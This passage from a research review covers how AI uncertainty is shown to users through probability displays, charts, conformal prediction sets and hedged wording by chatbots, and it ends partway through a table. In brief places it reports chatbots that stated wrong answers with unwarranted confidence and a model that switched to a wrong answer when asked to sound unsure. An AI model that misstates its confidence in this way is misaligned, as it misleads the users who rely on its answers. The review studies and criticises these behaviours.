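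As with Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, the advice was more accurate than people working alone (90% versus 64% for paintings), so the gain might disappear or reverse where the user is the better judge. The experiment also gave people no feedback on individual questions and did not follow them over time. In Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, by contrast, overconfident scores reduced the benefit of the advice.

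Exaggerating the displayed probability also raises an ethical objection, because it can mislead the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge this about their AI and say the method is not ready for practical use. In its defence, users already misread accurate probabilities, so an exaggerated one may leave them with a truer impression. Multicalibration avoids the objection because it displays the observed rate for similar cases.

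An exaggerated number is most harmful to a user who reads it correctly. With *s* = 1 and *m* = 1, a true 80% probability of "benign" would appear as 92%. That is above the physician's 90% threshold for skipping a biopsy, so she would send home a patient with a 20% chance of cancer.

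## Charts, intervals and prediction sets

A percentage shows how likely one answer is to be right, while a graphic can show a range of possible outcomes and how likely each is. This is especially useful when the answer is a quantity, such as the number of nurses a ward will need. Researchers studied such graphics in weather forecasts, maps and scientific papers before testing them with AI advice, and the earlier results don't always carry over.

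### Five ways to draw a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts that Friday's late shift will need 8 nurses, and the possible values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The ward manager has 9 nurses available, so her risk of being short is about 16%. The way the designer draws the forecast determines whether she can read that figure from the screen.

An error bar is a line through the forecast that usually marks a 95% interval, here from 6 to 10. She can see from it that 9 is inside the range, but not how much probability lies above 9. A density plot draws the bell curve, and the risk of a shortage is the share of the area under the curve to the right of 9. A violin plot is a density plot with its mirror image attached. Both plots show this risk, but she has to judge the areas by eye.

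A quantile dotplot lets a reader estimate a probability by counting dots. The designer divides the distribution into, say, 20 equally likely slices and draws one dot for each. If three dots in a demand forecast lie above 9, the chance that demand will exceed 9 is about 3 in 20. Animated sample outcomes, also called hypothetical outcome plots, show one possible value at a time. For the same forecast, demand would exceed 9 in about 16 of every 100 frames, but the reader would have to watch for a while to get a good estimate.

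Designers can also vary how a symbol looks, using thicker arrows for likelier outcomes or paler, more transparent or blurred marks for less certain ones. These cues fit easily on a crowded map or scan, but they usually show only which outcomes are more certain than others. The manager could see that Friday is less certain than Thursday, but not that her risk is 16%.

General visualisation research tends to favour formats that show frequencies. *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier experiments in which dotplots and animated outcomes communicated uncertainty well, while people drew poor inferences from bar charts with error bars. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) found that animated outcomes worked better than error bars or violin plots when people judged how reliably one quantity exceeds another. In a study by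 Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), quantile dotplots helped people decide when to leave for a bus. Neither experiment asked people whether to accept an AI system's answer over their own.

### Common misreadings

An interval looks like a boundary, so readers can take it for a hard limit. If the manager treats 10 as the most nurses she could need, she will sometimes have too few. In a month of about 90 shifts, the number needed will fall outside even a perfectly accurate 95% interval on four or five of them. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found a different error with weather forecasts. Some people who saw an interval for a single temperature mistook its two ends for the day's high and low.

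Readers can also mistake a sign of uncertainty for a property of the thing shown. US hurricane maps draw a cone around the forecast track, which widens because forecasters are less sure of the storm's later positions. Ruginski, Boone and colleagues (2016) found that people who saw the cone tended to think the storm would grow.

A third error is to read an average without its spread. Suppose a treatment lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 between patients. In a trial with 100 treated patients, the 95% interval for the average is roughly 3 to 7, but the interval for a single patient runs from −15 to 25. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed people one of these two kinds of interval. Those who saw the interval for the average overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it.

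Even a display that people read correctly may lower their trust. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) showed 161 people maps of topics such as health and crime, some of which used blurred circles for uncertain values. Trust fell as the uncertainty on the map rose, but people trusted maps with mostly low uncertainty about as much as maps that showed none. The fall may have been justified because the data were less certain, but the study did not measure how far trust should have fallen. Srivastava and colleagues also cite an experiment in which weather maps with intervals led people to take better precautions without reducing trust.

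### Charts attached to AI advice

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested forecasts much like the ward manager's with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or assistant managers. The 30-day forecasts covered care demand and staff absences and came in three versions. The first showed only a forecast line. The second added a shaded band for the 95% interval, with a note explaining that a wider band meant more uncertainty. The third also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the test questions.

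The staff had little trouble finding the days that needed action, which the screen highlighted. They averaged at least 0.94 with every version, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. They scored lower when asked about the certainty of the forecasts. For finding the days with the least certain forecast of absences, they averaged 0.31 with the band and 0.50 when they could also see past performance. For the days with the most certain forecast of care demand, they averaged 0.38 with the band and 0.28 when they could also see past performance.

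Many people had looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its widest or narrowest. For example, if the band runs from 5 to 9 on Monday and from 10 to 11 on Tuesday, Monday is less certain because its band is wider, but the highest point is on Tuesday. The explanatory note did not correct this mistake.

The band also lowered people's confidence in their decisions, from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. With past performance added, confidence was 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either figure. The drop was probably not a useful correction for overconfidence, because people who misread the band could not tell which days called for more caution. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between versions. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty, and another suggested planning spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict.

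Simpler symbols may be easier to act on. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 50 crowd workers, and then another 27, estimated how graduate school applicants would rank, with help from a statistical model. For each applicant, they either adopted the model's prediction or entered their own. They saw the prediction alone, with a violin plot, or with a row of question marks in which more gold marks meant more uncertainty.

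| Share of trials in which people adopted the prediction | First group, low uncertainty | First group, high uncertainty | Second group, low uncertainty | Second group, high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 59% | 58% | 56% | 38% |
| With violin plot | 65% | 53% | 69% | 44% |
| With question marks | 74% | 52% | 70% | 30% |

With question marks, people adopted low-uncertainty predictions more often than high-uncertainty ones by 22 points in the first group and 40 in the second. With the prediction alone, the gaps were 1 and 18. Taken together, the two displays significantly increased adoption when uncertainty was low but had no significant effect when it was high. The question marks' advantage over the violin plot is less certain, because it was significant for only one kind of case in each group, and not the same kind. (The paper's text puts adoption of low-uncertainty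 predictions without a display at 35–40%, which contradicts the 59% and 56% in its own chart.)

People gave the model higher trust ratings when they saw the violin plot, although the question marks seemed to guide their choices better. A designer who relied on the trust ratings would have picked the wrong display. Neither display made people's final estimates significantly more accurate. The high-uncertainty applicants had unusual records that were probably hard for people to judge too, so people who rejected the model's prediction did not have a better one of their own. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had found the same problem with confidence scores.

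Simple symbols also discard information. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) asked 104 people to answer ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an AI had supposedly ranked. Half saw a decimal score beside each reply, and half saw a traffic light. For two of the emails, the top-ranked reply was wrong and the second-ranked reply was correct.

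| Scores of the top two replies | Traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

In the first case, the red light may have put people off the correct reply. In the second, two yellow lights presented the replies as equally good, so people had to compare them, while the decimals still showed which one was rated higher. There was only one email of each kind, so differences in difficulty between the emails could also explain the results. Across all ten emails, the decimals group got 92% correct and the traffic-light group got 91%. Every participant saw some display of uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show whether either format was better than none.

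The evidence that frequencies help people use AI advice is weaker than the evidence from general visualisation research. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer experiment by Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) as evidence that stating uncertainty as a frequency helps people adjust their reliance on AI, but Markus and colleagues cite it as inconclusive. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2024) report that people made better decisions when they saw calibrated uncertainty for each case than when they saw predictions alone, and the benefit held across several formats. This suggests that the quality of the estimate can matter more than the format, as long as people can understand the format.

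### Size, colour and transparency

Studies of symbols that change in appearance have focused on trust and confidence. Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, showed 147 people nine scenes from simple video games with predictions that supposedly came from an AI. Participants chose a move, then saw the same scene with the predictions' uncertainty displayed and chose again. Thicker arrows marked the more likely paths of ghosts in Pac-Man, more vivid squares marked more certain predictions in Minesweeper, and brighter shades of green marked better shots in a football game.

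Trust rose for 48% of participants and fell for 52%, while confidence rose for 44% and fell for 56%. Among those who started with a negative view of AI, trust rose for 58%. The researchers concluded that size had the strongest effect on trust. But each format appeared in only one game, so the study cannot separate the effect of thicker arrows from the effect of playing Pac-Man. The researchers also acknowledge that they made up the predictions, so there was no real reliability for trust to match.

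*Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) used forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Each forecast was a small image with coloured bands showing a patient's predicted condition at four points over two years. Green meant normal, blue meant mild impairment and red meant Alzheimer's. In the binary version, a strip at the edge showed only whether uncertainty was high or low. The continuous version also made uncertain colours darker and duller.

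The 37 general users, mostly graduate students, trusted the binary version more when they rated it after each case (7.19 against 6.22 out of 10), but after seeing all the cases in a format, they rated the continuous version as more reliable (6.92 against 4.87). Some said the continuous version's blurred transitions made predictions vague, which is a risk whenever designers use one colour to show both a diagnosis and how certain it is. Confidence was higher with the binary version (8.70 against 6.83). However, the paper gives the same two confidence averages when comparing people who were told more about the model with people who were told less, so one of these pairs may be a mistake.

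A second study, with ten experts, found a much larger preference for the continuous version, which scored 8.2 for trustworthiness against 1.8 for the binary one. On all four trust questions, the two averages add up to 10 and have identical standard deviations. This would happen if each expert had divided ten points between the two formats. If so, the scores would measure which format the experts preferred, not how much they trusted either one. The experts were nevertheless more confident in their decisions with the binary version. The paper also reports that they changed their judgement between formats in 23 of 66 cases, although ten experts with six patients each would give only 60.

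Neither study reports whether people's decisions were right, so neither can show that a display improved trust calibration. The nurse-scheduling study tested comprehension but not whether reliance matched the forecasts' accuracy. Zhao and colleagues came closer, because they compared reliance with the model's uncertainty and measured errors. Markus and colleagues counted correct answers.

### Showing where uncertainty comes from

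Nine of the 16 hospital staff in the nurse-scheduling study wanted explanations to go with the forecasts, and one wondered why absences were predictable on some days and not on others. The reconstruction method of Wang and colleagues can answer a similar question for medical predictions. It weights the reconstruction error for each feature by that feature's importance to the prediction:

$$u(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

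Here $x_j$ is the patient's value for feature *j*, $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstructed value and $\omega_j$ is the feature's weight. The total is the uncertainty score, and each term is one feature's share of it. In one wrong prediction of lung cancer, the total was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist said that doctors needed to know how much the patient smoked, not just whether they did. A breakdown by feature can help doctors decide what to find out next, which a single score cannot.

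Wang and colleagues tested these explanations with five medical experts and nine images of blood cells. The model was wrong on six of the images. After seeing the prediction and its uncertainty score, the experts agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to those six. The researchers concluded that scores alone do not prevent over-reliance. But the scores may still have reduced over-reliance, because no expert saw the predictions without them. Three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who trusted the display would have accepted them.

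The experts then saw which parts of each image contributed to the uncertainty and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had changed. Their confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the most dangerous kind because nothing warns the user. These changes were self-reported, and the experts did not make a second diagnosis.

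Another proposal is to show aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, so that the physician can tell whether to order a different test or ask a colleague. None of these AI studies compared a combined display with a separated one, so they offer no evidence that users would benefit. Zhao and colleagues cite visualisation research in which dotplots helped people reason about both "direct" uncertainty (doubt about an outcome) and "indirect" uncertainty (doubt about the evidence behind a forecast), but this distinction is not quite the same as the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A separated display would also give users two quantities to interpret, when many of the hospital staff misread one. If the model's split between the two types is unreliable, as Ulmer and colleagues warn it often is, the physician could choose the wrong remedy.

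### How to build a prediction set

In the customer-service experiment, two yellow lights worked as a shortlist. A prediction set is a shortlist built to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. The usual way to build one is split conformal prediction, which gets its name from splitting some labelled cases off from the training data.

Suppose the software for breast scans gives probabilities for four diagnoses: cyst, fibroadenoma (a benign growth), scar tissue and cancer. An engineer wants sets that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

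1. She collects 99 scans with confirmed diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. For each scan, she subtracts the probability that the model gave to the confirmed diagnosis from 1. A score near 0 means the model favoured the right diagnosis, and a score near 1 means it almost ruled it out.
3. She sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off, *q*. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new scan, the software lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

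In symbols, the set for scan *x* is

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q\,\}.$$

If a scan gets 93% for cyst, the prediction set contains only "cyst". If it gets 50% for cyst, 28% for fibroadenoma, 20% for cancer and 2% for scar tissue, the set contains the first three.

Using the 90th score as the cut-off gives the set a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis, provided the new scan comes from the same population as the other 99. Ignoring ties, the new scan's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted, and the set contains the true diagnosis whenever that score takes one of the first 90. With *n* calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the engineer takes the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

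The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model still reaches 90% coverage, but it needs longer lists. The method also works for quantities. If an engineer measures the errors of 99 past staffing forecasts and the 90th smallest is 1.6 nurses, the interval for the next shift is the forecast plus or minus 1.6. Every interval has the same width unless she first scales the errors by how hard each day was to predict.

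Prediction sets don't account for how harmful each mistake would be. With a cut-off of 0.85, the software leaves cancer off the list when it estimates the probability of cancer at 14%. The physician wants a biopsy whenever that probability is above 10%, so if the 14% is accurate, she should order one even though cancer isn't on the patient's list.

### What people do with prediction sets

Trials of prediction sets have mostly measured accuracy on labelling tasks. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, found that people did better with conformal sets than with the model's single best answer. Some of the sets were too long to be useful, so the researchers also tested a system that left some cases to the person without advice and gave shorter sets for the rest. People found the shorter sets more useful.

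A prediction set can help by ruling out wrong answers, and its length can warn the user that a case is difficult. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial comparing conformal sets with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage, meaning both were built to contain the correct answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. Since coverage was the same, the benefit probably came from varying the length, with shorter lists for easy cases and longer ones for hard cases.

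Whether prediction sets help people more than a single answer depends on the task. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that on easy images, sets were no better than the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers, and sometimes worse. Sets helped most with images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the sets were small. This is encouraging because ordinary confidence scores are least dependable on such images, although the sets' coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these images either.

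People may also do better if they have to choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,751 participants, who were more accurate when the system allowed only answers in the set than when they could also choose others. If the set contains the right answer in 95 of 100 cases, the restriction can turn at most 5 right answers into wrong ones, and in the 95 it prevents users from choosing a wrong answer outside the set. But a hospital could hardly forbid a physician to diagnose a cancer that the software had left out of the set.

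### Average coverage and the case in hand

The 90% guarantee describes the method's performance over many cases. Suppose the software produces sets for 1,000 scans, 900 from the familiar group of patients and 100 from the group that the training data barely covered. The sets contain the true diagnosis for 846 of the first group (94%) and 54 of the second (54%). The total is 900 out of 1,000, which meets the guarantee, but a physician who knows her patient belongs to the second group should expect the set to be right only 54% of the time.

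In an extreme case, a program could list all four possible diagnoses for nine out of ten scans, chosen at random, and list none for the tenth. Its coverage would be 90%, yet anyone looking at an individual list could tell whether it contained the correct diagnosis.

The guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration cases the engineer might have collected. If she sets the cut-off using 99 scans, the software's long-run coverage will typically be about three percentage points above or below 90%. With 999 scans, the typical difference is about one point. If new cases differ from the calibration cases, the argument about ranks no longer holds and coverage could fall much further.

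Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that when cases vary continuously, no method can guarantee useful coverage for every possible case without further assumptions about the data. A practical compromise is to calculate a separate cut-off for each important group of patients, much as multicalibration corrects scores group by group. For 90% coverage, each group needs at least nine labelled cases. With exactly nine, the cut-off is the group's highest score, so one unusual patient could make every list in that group long. A hospital that divided its scans by age, tissue density and medical history together would soon have groups with fewer than nine cases.

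## Uncertainty put into words by language models

Most chatbot users judge how sure the system is from the wording of its answer, because they never see a score, a chart or a prediction set. That wording is often uninformative. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses, and it never declined to answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites earlier research in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate.

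### What people infer from ordinary answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's confidence its answers convey to readers. Each of the 301 participants in their two main experiments judged 40 answers from one of three models, all now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

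The calibration gap is the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between these estimates and the model's internal probabilities, and the discrimination gap is the difference in AUC.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, people reading ordinary wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, people reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
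| AUC, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people reading ordinary wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The two gaps don't always occur together. On the trivia questions, people's estimates were almost as well calibrated as the model's, but these people were no better at picking out wrong answers than those who judged the other two models. Knowledge of the subject didn't clearly help either. Among people judging GPT-3.5, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic had an AUC of 0.600, and the rest had 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

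In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement of about nine words. People's confidence rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure", so they understood the phrases. It also rose with length, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). People seem to have treated length as a sign of accuracy.

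### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then tested a simple rule for choosing the wording. If *p* is the model's internal confidence and θ₁ and θ₂ are two cut-offs, the rule is

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2. \end{cases}$$

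The researchers simulated a system that followed this rule by keeping only the judgements from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's estimates improved on both measures for all three models, as the table shows, although no participant used such a system.

The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same judgements, which makes the results look better than they are. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.203 and their AUC was 0.649, both better than with ordinary wording.

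The best cut-offs also differed between models, so the same phrase could stand for different probabilities. The cut-offs were 65% and 75% for GPT-3.5 and 50% and 70% for PaLM 2, so 73% confidence would be "somewhat sure" for GPT-3.5 but "sure" for PaLM 2. Three phrases would also be too few for the physician with the breast scans, who can skip a biopsy only when "benign" is more than 90% likely to be right. GPT-3.5's "sure" would cover everything above 75%, so she couldn't use it to decide whether to skip one.

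Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not ask for their answers to the trivia questions. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like the participants in the income-prediction study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, they could learn when to doubt the AI but had no better answer of their own.

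Asking a model for a particular tone can also change its answer. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a physics question about two colliding carts, but when the researchers asked for a very short explanation of why it was not sure, it wrote a doubtful sentence and then named a different, wrong option as correct. To reduce this risk, the researchers ran a further experiment with 81 people in which the models rewrote their existing explanations, and the results were similar.

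### Personal and impersonal hedges

Hedges can help people answer more accurately when they have another way to find the truth. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 US crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw AI answers, four right and four wrong, based on responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was personal for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

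| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with personal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Right overall | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 40% | 48% |

Only the group that saw personal hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often and was significantly more accurate than the group that saw no hedges. The gain in accuracy came mostly from questions the AI got wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in how often people clicked links or searched for themselves. But people who saw personal hedges reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged answers.

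Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The hedges could still help because the AI was right only half the time, and anything that made people more cautious was likely to improve their results. With a more accurate system, random hedges could do harm. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, a hedge on a wrong answer raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, but a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, hedging a randomly chosen answer would lower their expected accuracy by nine percentage points. Hedges from such a system would be useful only if they were mainly on wrong answers.

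Personal hedges may also have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the personal-hedge group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. But they were less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges). Impersonal hedges did not have this effect.

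### How people interpret a phrase

Small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on answers with different openings. Reliance was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages they report are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

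People differ widely around averages like these. According to Ulmer and colleagues, earlier studies found that speakers and listeners used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one. They took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two were equally common. Listeners know that speakers soften bad news, and they may correct for it. A patient who reads that cancer is "possible" could therefore infer a higher probability than the phrase was meant to express.

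Numbers are less vague than words but can suggest too much precision. Listeners usually treat a round figure such as 65% as an approximation, while 52% sounds exact, even if the system has no basis for such precision. Ulmer and colleagues also report that people tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words and receiving it in numbers, although this varies by field.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) describes earlier research in which people relied on plain statements, which express neither confidence nor doubt, even more than on strongly worded ones. The same research found that models' answers rarely express either unless the prompt requests it, so most of their answers are the kind people rely on most.

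### Reliance across languages

Hedging habits differ between languages, and models partly reproduce these differences. Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all since superseded, answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. The prompts asked the models to include a phrase showing how sure they were. Hedges made up 59% of GPT-4o's phrases in Japanese, where speakers hedge often. Strong expressions of certainty made up 80% of its phrases in Mandarin and 42% in English.

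When GPT-4o used a strong expression, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. It was wrong on 19% of all the English questions, so strong wording was some evidence that an English answer was right. Strong wording was no evidence of this for the larger Llama model, which was wrong on 36% of its strongly worded English answers and 33% of its English answers overall.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and each of three other languages: French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's response, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. Each person did half the questions in English and half in their other language.

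| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product of the two ("over-reliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Participants relied more on answers in Japanese than in English whether the opening was weak, moderate or strong. They discounted the hedges, so people are not necessarily safer in Japanese even though the models hedge more. The risk figure covers only strongly worded answers, so it does not show whether Japanese speakers would accept more wrong answers overall. That also depends on how often a model hedges and how often people accept its hedged mistakes.

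These results make it risky to choose hedges in English and translate them. Each language would need its own measurements of how people respond to a phrase.

### Training models to hedge

Models may hedge so little partly because they are trained on people's preferences. Post-training often uses a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, reward models scored plain statements higher than strongly worded ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. People also prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may produce answers that are too convincing. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that a model may generate whatever explanation best fits the answer it has already given.

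Users don't always prefer certainty, though. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. This doesn't show that models should express medium uncertainty, because users may prefer a phrase that misrepresents how likely an answer is to be right.

One common way to teach a model to hedge is to first estimate its confidence, for example from token probabilities or agreement between sampled answers. Engineers translate each estimate into a phrase, add the phrase to the answer and train the model on the result. Another method, LACIE (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), uses a speaker model that answers questions and a listener model that accepts or rejects the answers. The researchers then train the speaker on pairs of better and worse answers. They construct these pairs using the speaker's uncertainty,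 the listener's decision and whether the answer was correct.

Work from 2026 often aims for "faithful" expression, wording that matches the model's own confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses prompts. One prompt assigns numbers to 17 phrases, including "almost certain" (0.92), "highly likely" (0.87), "likely" (0.71), "probably" (0.69) and "probable" (0.68).

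An answer can be worded faithfully and still be wrong. In the earlier example, seven of ten sampled answers named Sydney as Australia's capital, so "it's likely Sydney" would faithfully express 70% confidence in a false claim. Faithful wording is well calibrated only if the underlying confidence is. The list also makes finer distinctions than readers are likely to notice. The physician's 90% threshold falls between "almost certain" and "highly likely", and she might not treat those two phrases differently.

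Another approach changes the wording after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a collection of hedges, each with a probability distribution for how confident it sounds. A distribution suits a word like "possible" better than a single number does. A language model receives the original answer and a set of suitable hedges, then rewrites the answer to sound as confident as those hedges without changing its meaning. But the distributions are based on ratings from language models, which may not interpret the phrases as human readers do. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) instead used human ratings of sentences that a language model wrote at five levels, from high confidence to a refusal to answer.

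### Whether a chatbot should hedge like a person

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate the way people express uncertainty, an approach they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". Readers already know how to interpret human hedges, and a vague phrase can be more honest than a percentage when nobody can calculate the probability reliably. Hedging may also make trust last longer. In experiments on human speakers, those who sounded confident were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they were wrong, while trust in those who hedged held up better.

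This approach requires more than adding "I think" to answers. A person tends to use the same phrase for similar levels of confidence, so a reader can learn what that person means by "probably". Commercial models are much less consistent. When Ulmer and colleagues gave them trivia questions in a neutral setting, most expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, but not both, or didn't express it at all. When the models played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty about the same questions, often in both forms. Users can't learn what a model's hedges mean if the hedges change with the role the model is playing.

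The main objection is that users can take a human manner as evidence that a system is trustworthy. A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure" may seem honest and self-aware, and users may then trust its other answers more than they should. Kim and colleagues raised this concern and also warned that someone could add hedges to false content to make it more persuasive.

Their experiment did not support the first concern. Participants rated the AI with personal hedges about as humanlike as the AI without hedges (3.00 and 3.07 out of 5) and, if anything, trusted its unhedged mistakes less. But people can respond to a machine socially without realising it, and a single session of eight questions cannot show how they would respond after months of use. A few participants also saw the hedges as an attempt to seem human or avoid blame.

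Ulmer and colleagues reply that they don't want to make models seem more human. They think users will treat chatbots somewhat like people anyway, and that clearer expressions of uncertainty would reduce the risks. That defence depends on hedges appearing where mistakes are more likely. If a model's confidence estimates are poor, imitating how people express uncertainty would make it sound careful without making its hedges more informative.

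## Labels and highlights on chatbot answers

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" covers a whole answer, even though its claims may not be equally reliable. A designer who wants to show uncertainty beside the text has to choose whether to attach it to the whole answer, each claim or step of reasoning, or each word.

Suppose the physician asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's records, and the summary makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. On average nine of the ten claims will be right, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A designer could truthfully label the whole summary "90%" or "35%", depending on which of these the label is meant to show. With either label, the physician still wouldn't know whether to believe the claim that matters most to her, that the patient has no family history of breast cancer.

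A separate score for each claim would help with that, but she would have ten scores to read. Marks on single words can point to a doubtful dose or date, but a long answer has hundreds of words, and a false claim can consist entirely of words to which the model assigned a high probability.

### Whole answers, steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues compared these three levels of detail in an experiment with 192 US adults, 48 in each of four groups. Most were graduates, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could also follow links in the answers or search the web. Every group read the same text, but one group saw no sign of uncertainty.

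The whole-answer group saw a red bar whose length showed the model's self-reported uncertainty. The step group saw a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The word group saw red shading that grew darker as token probability fell, and could hide the shading below a threshold they chose.

| | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
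| Source of the uncertainty | None | Percentage the model stated | Percentages the model stated | Token probabilities |
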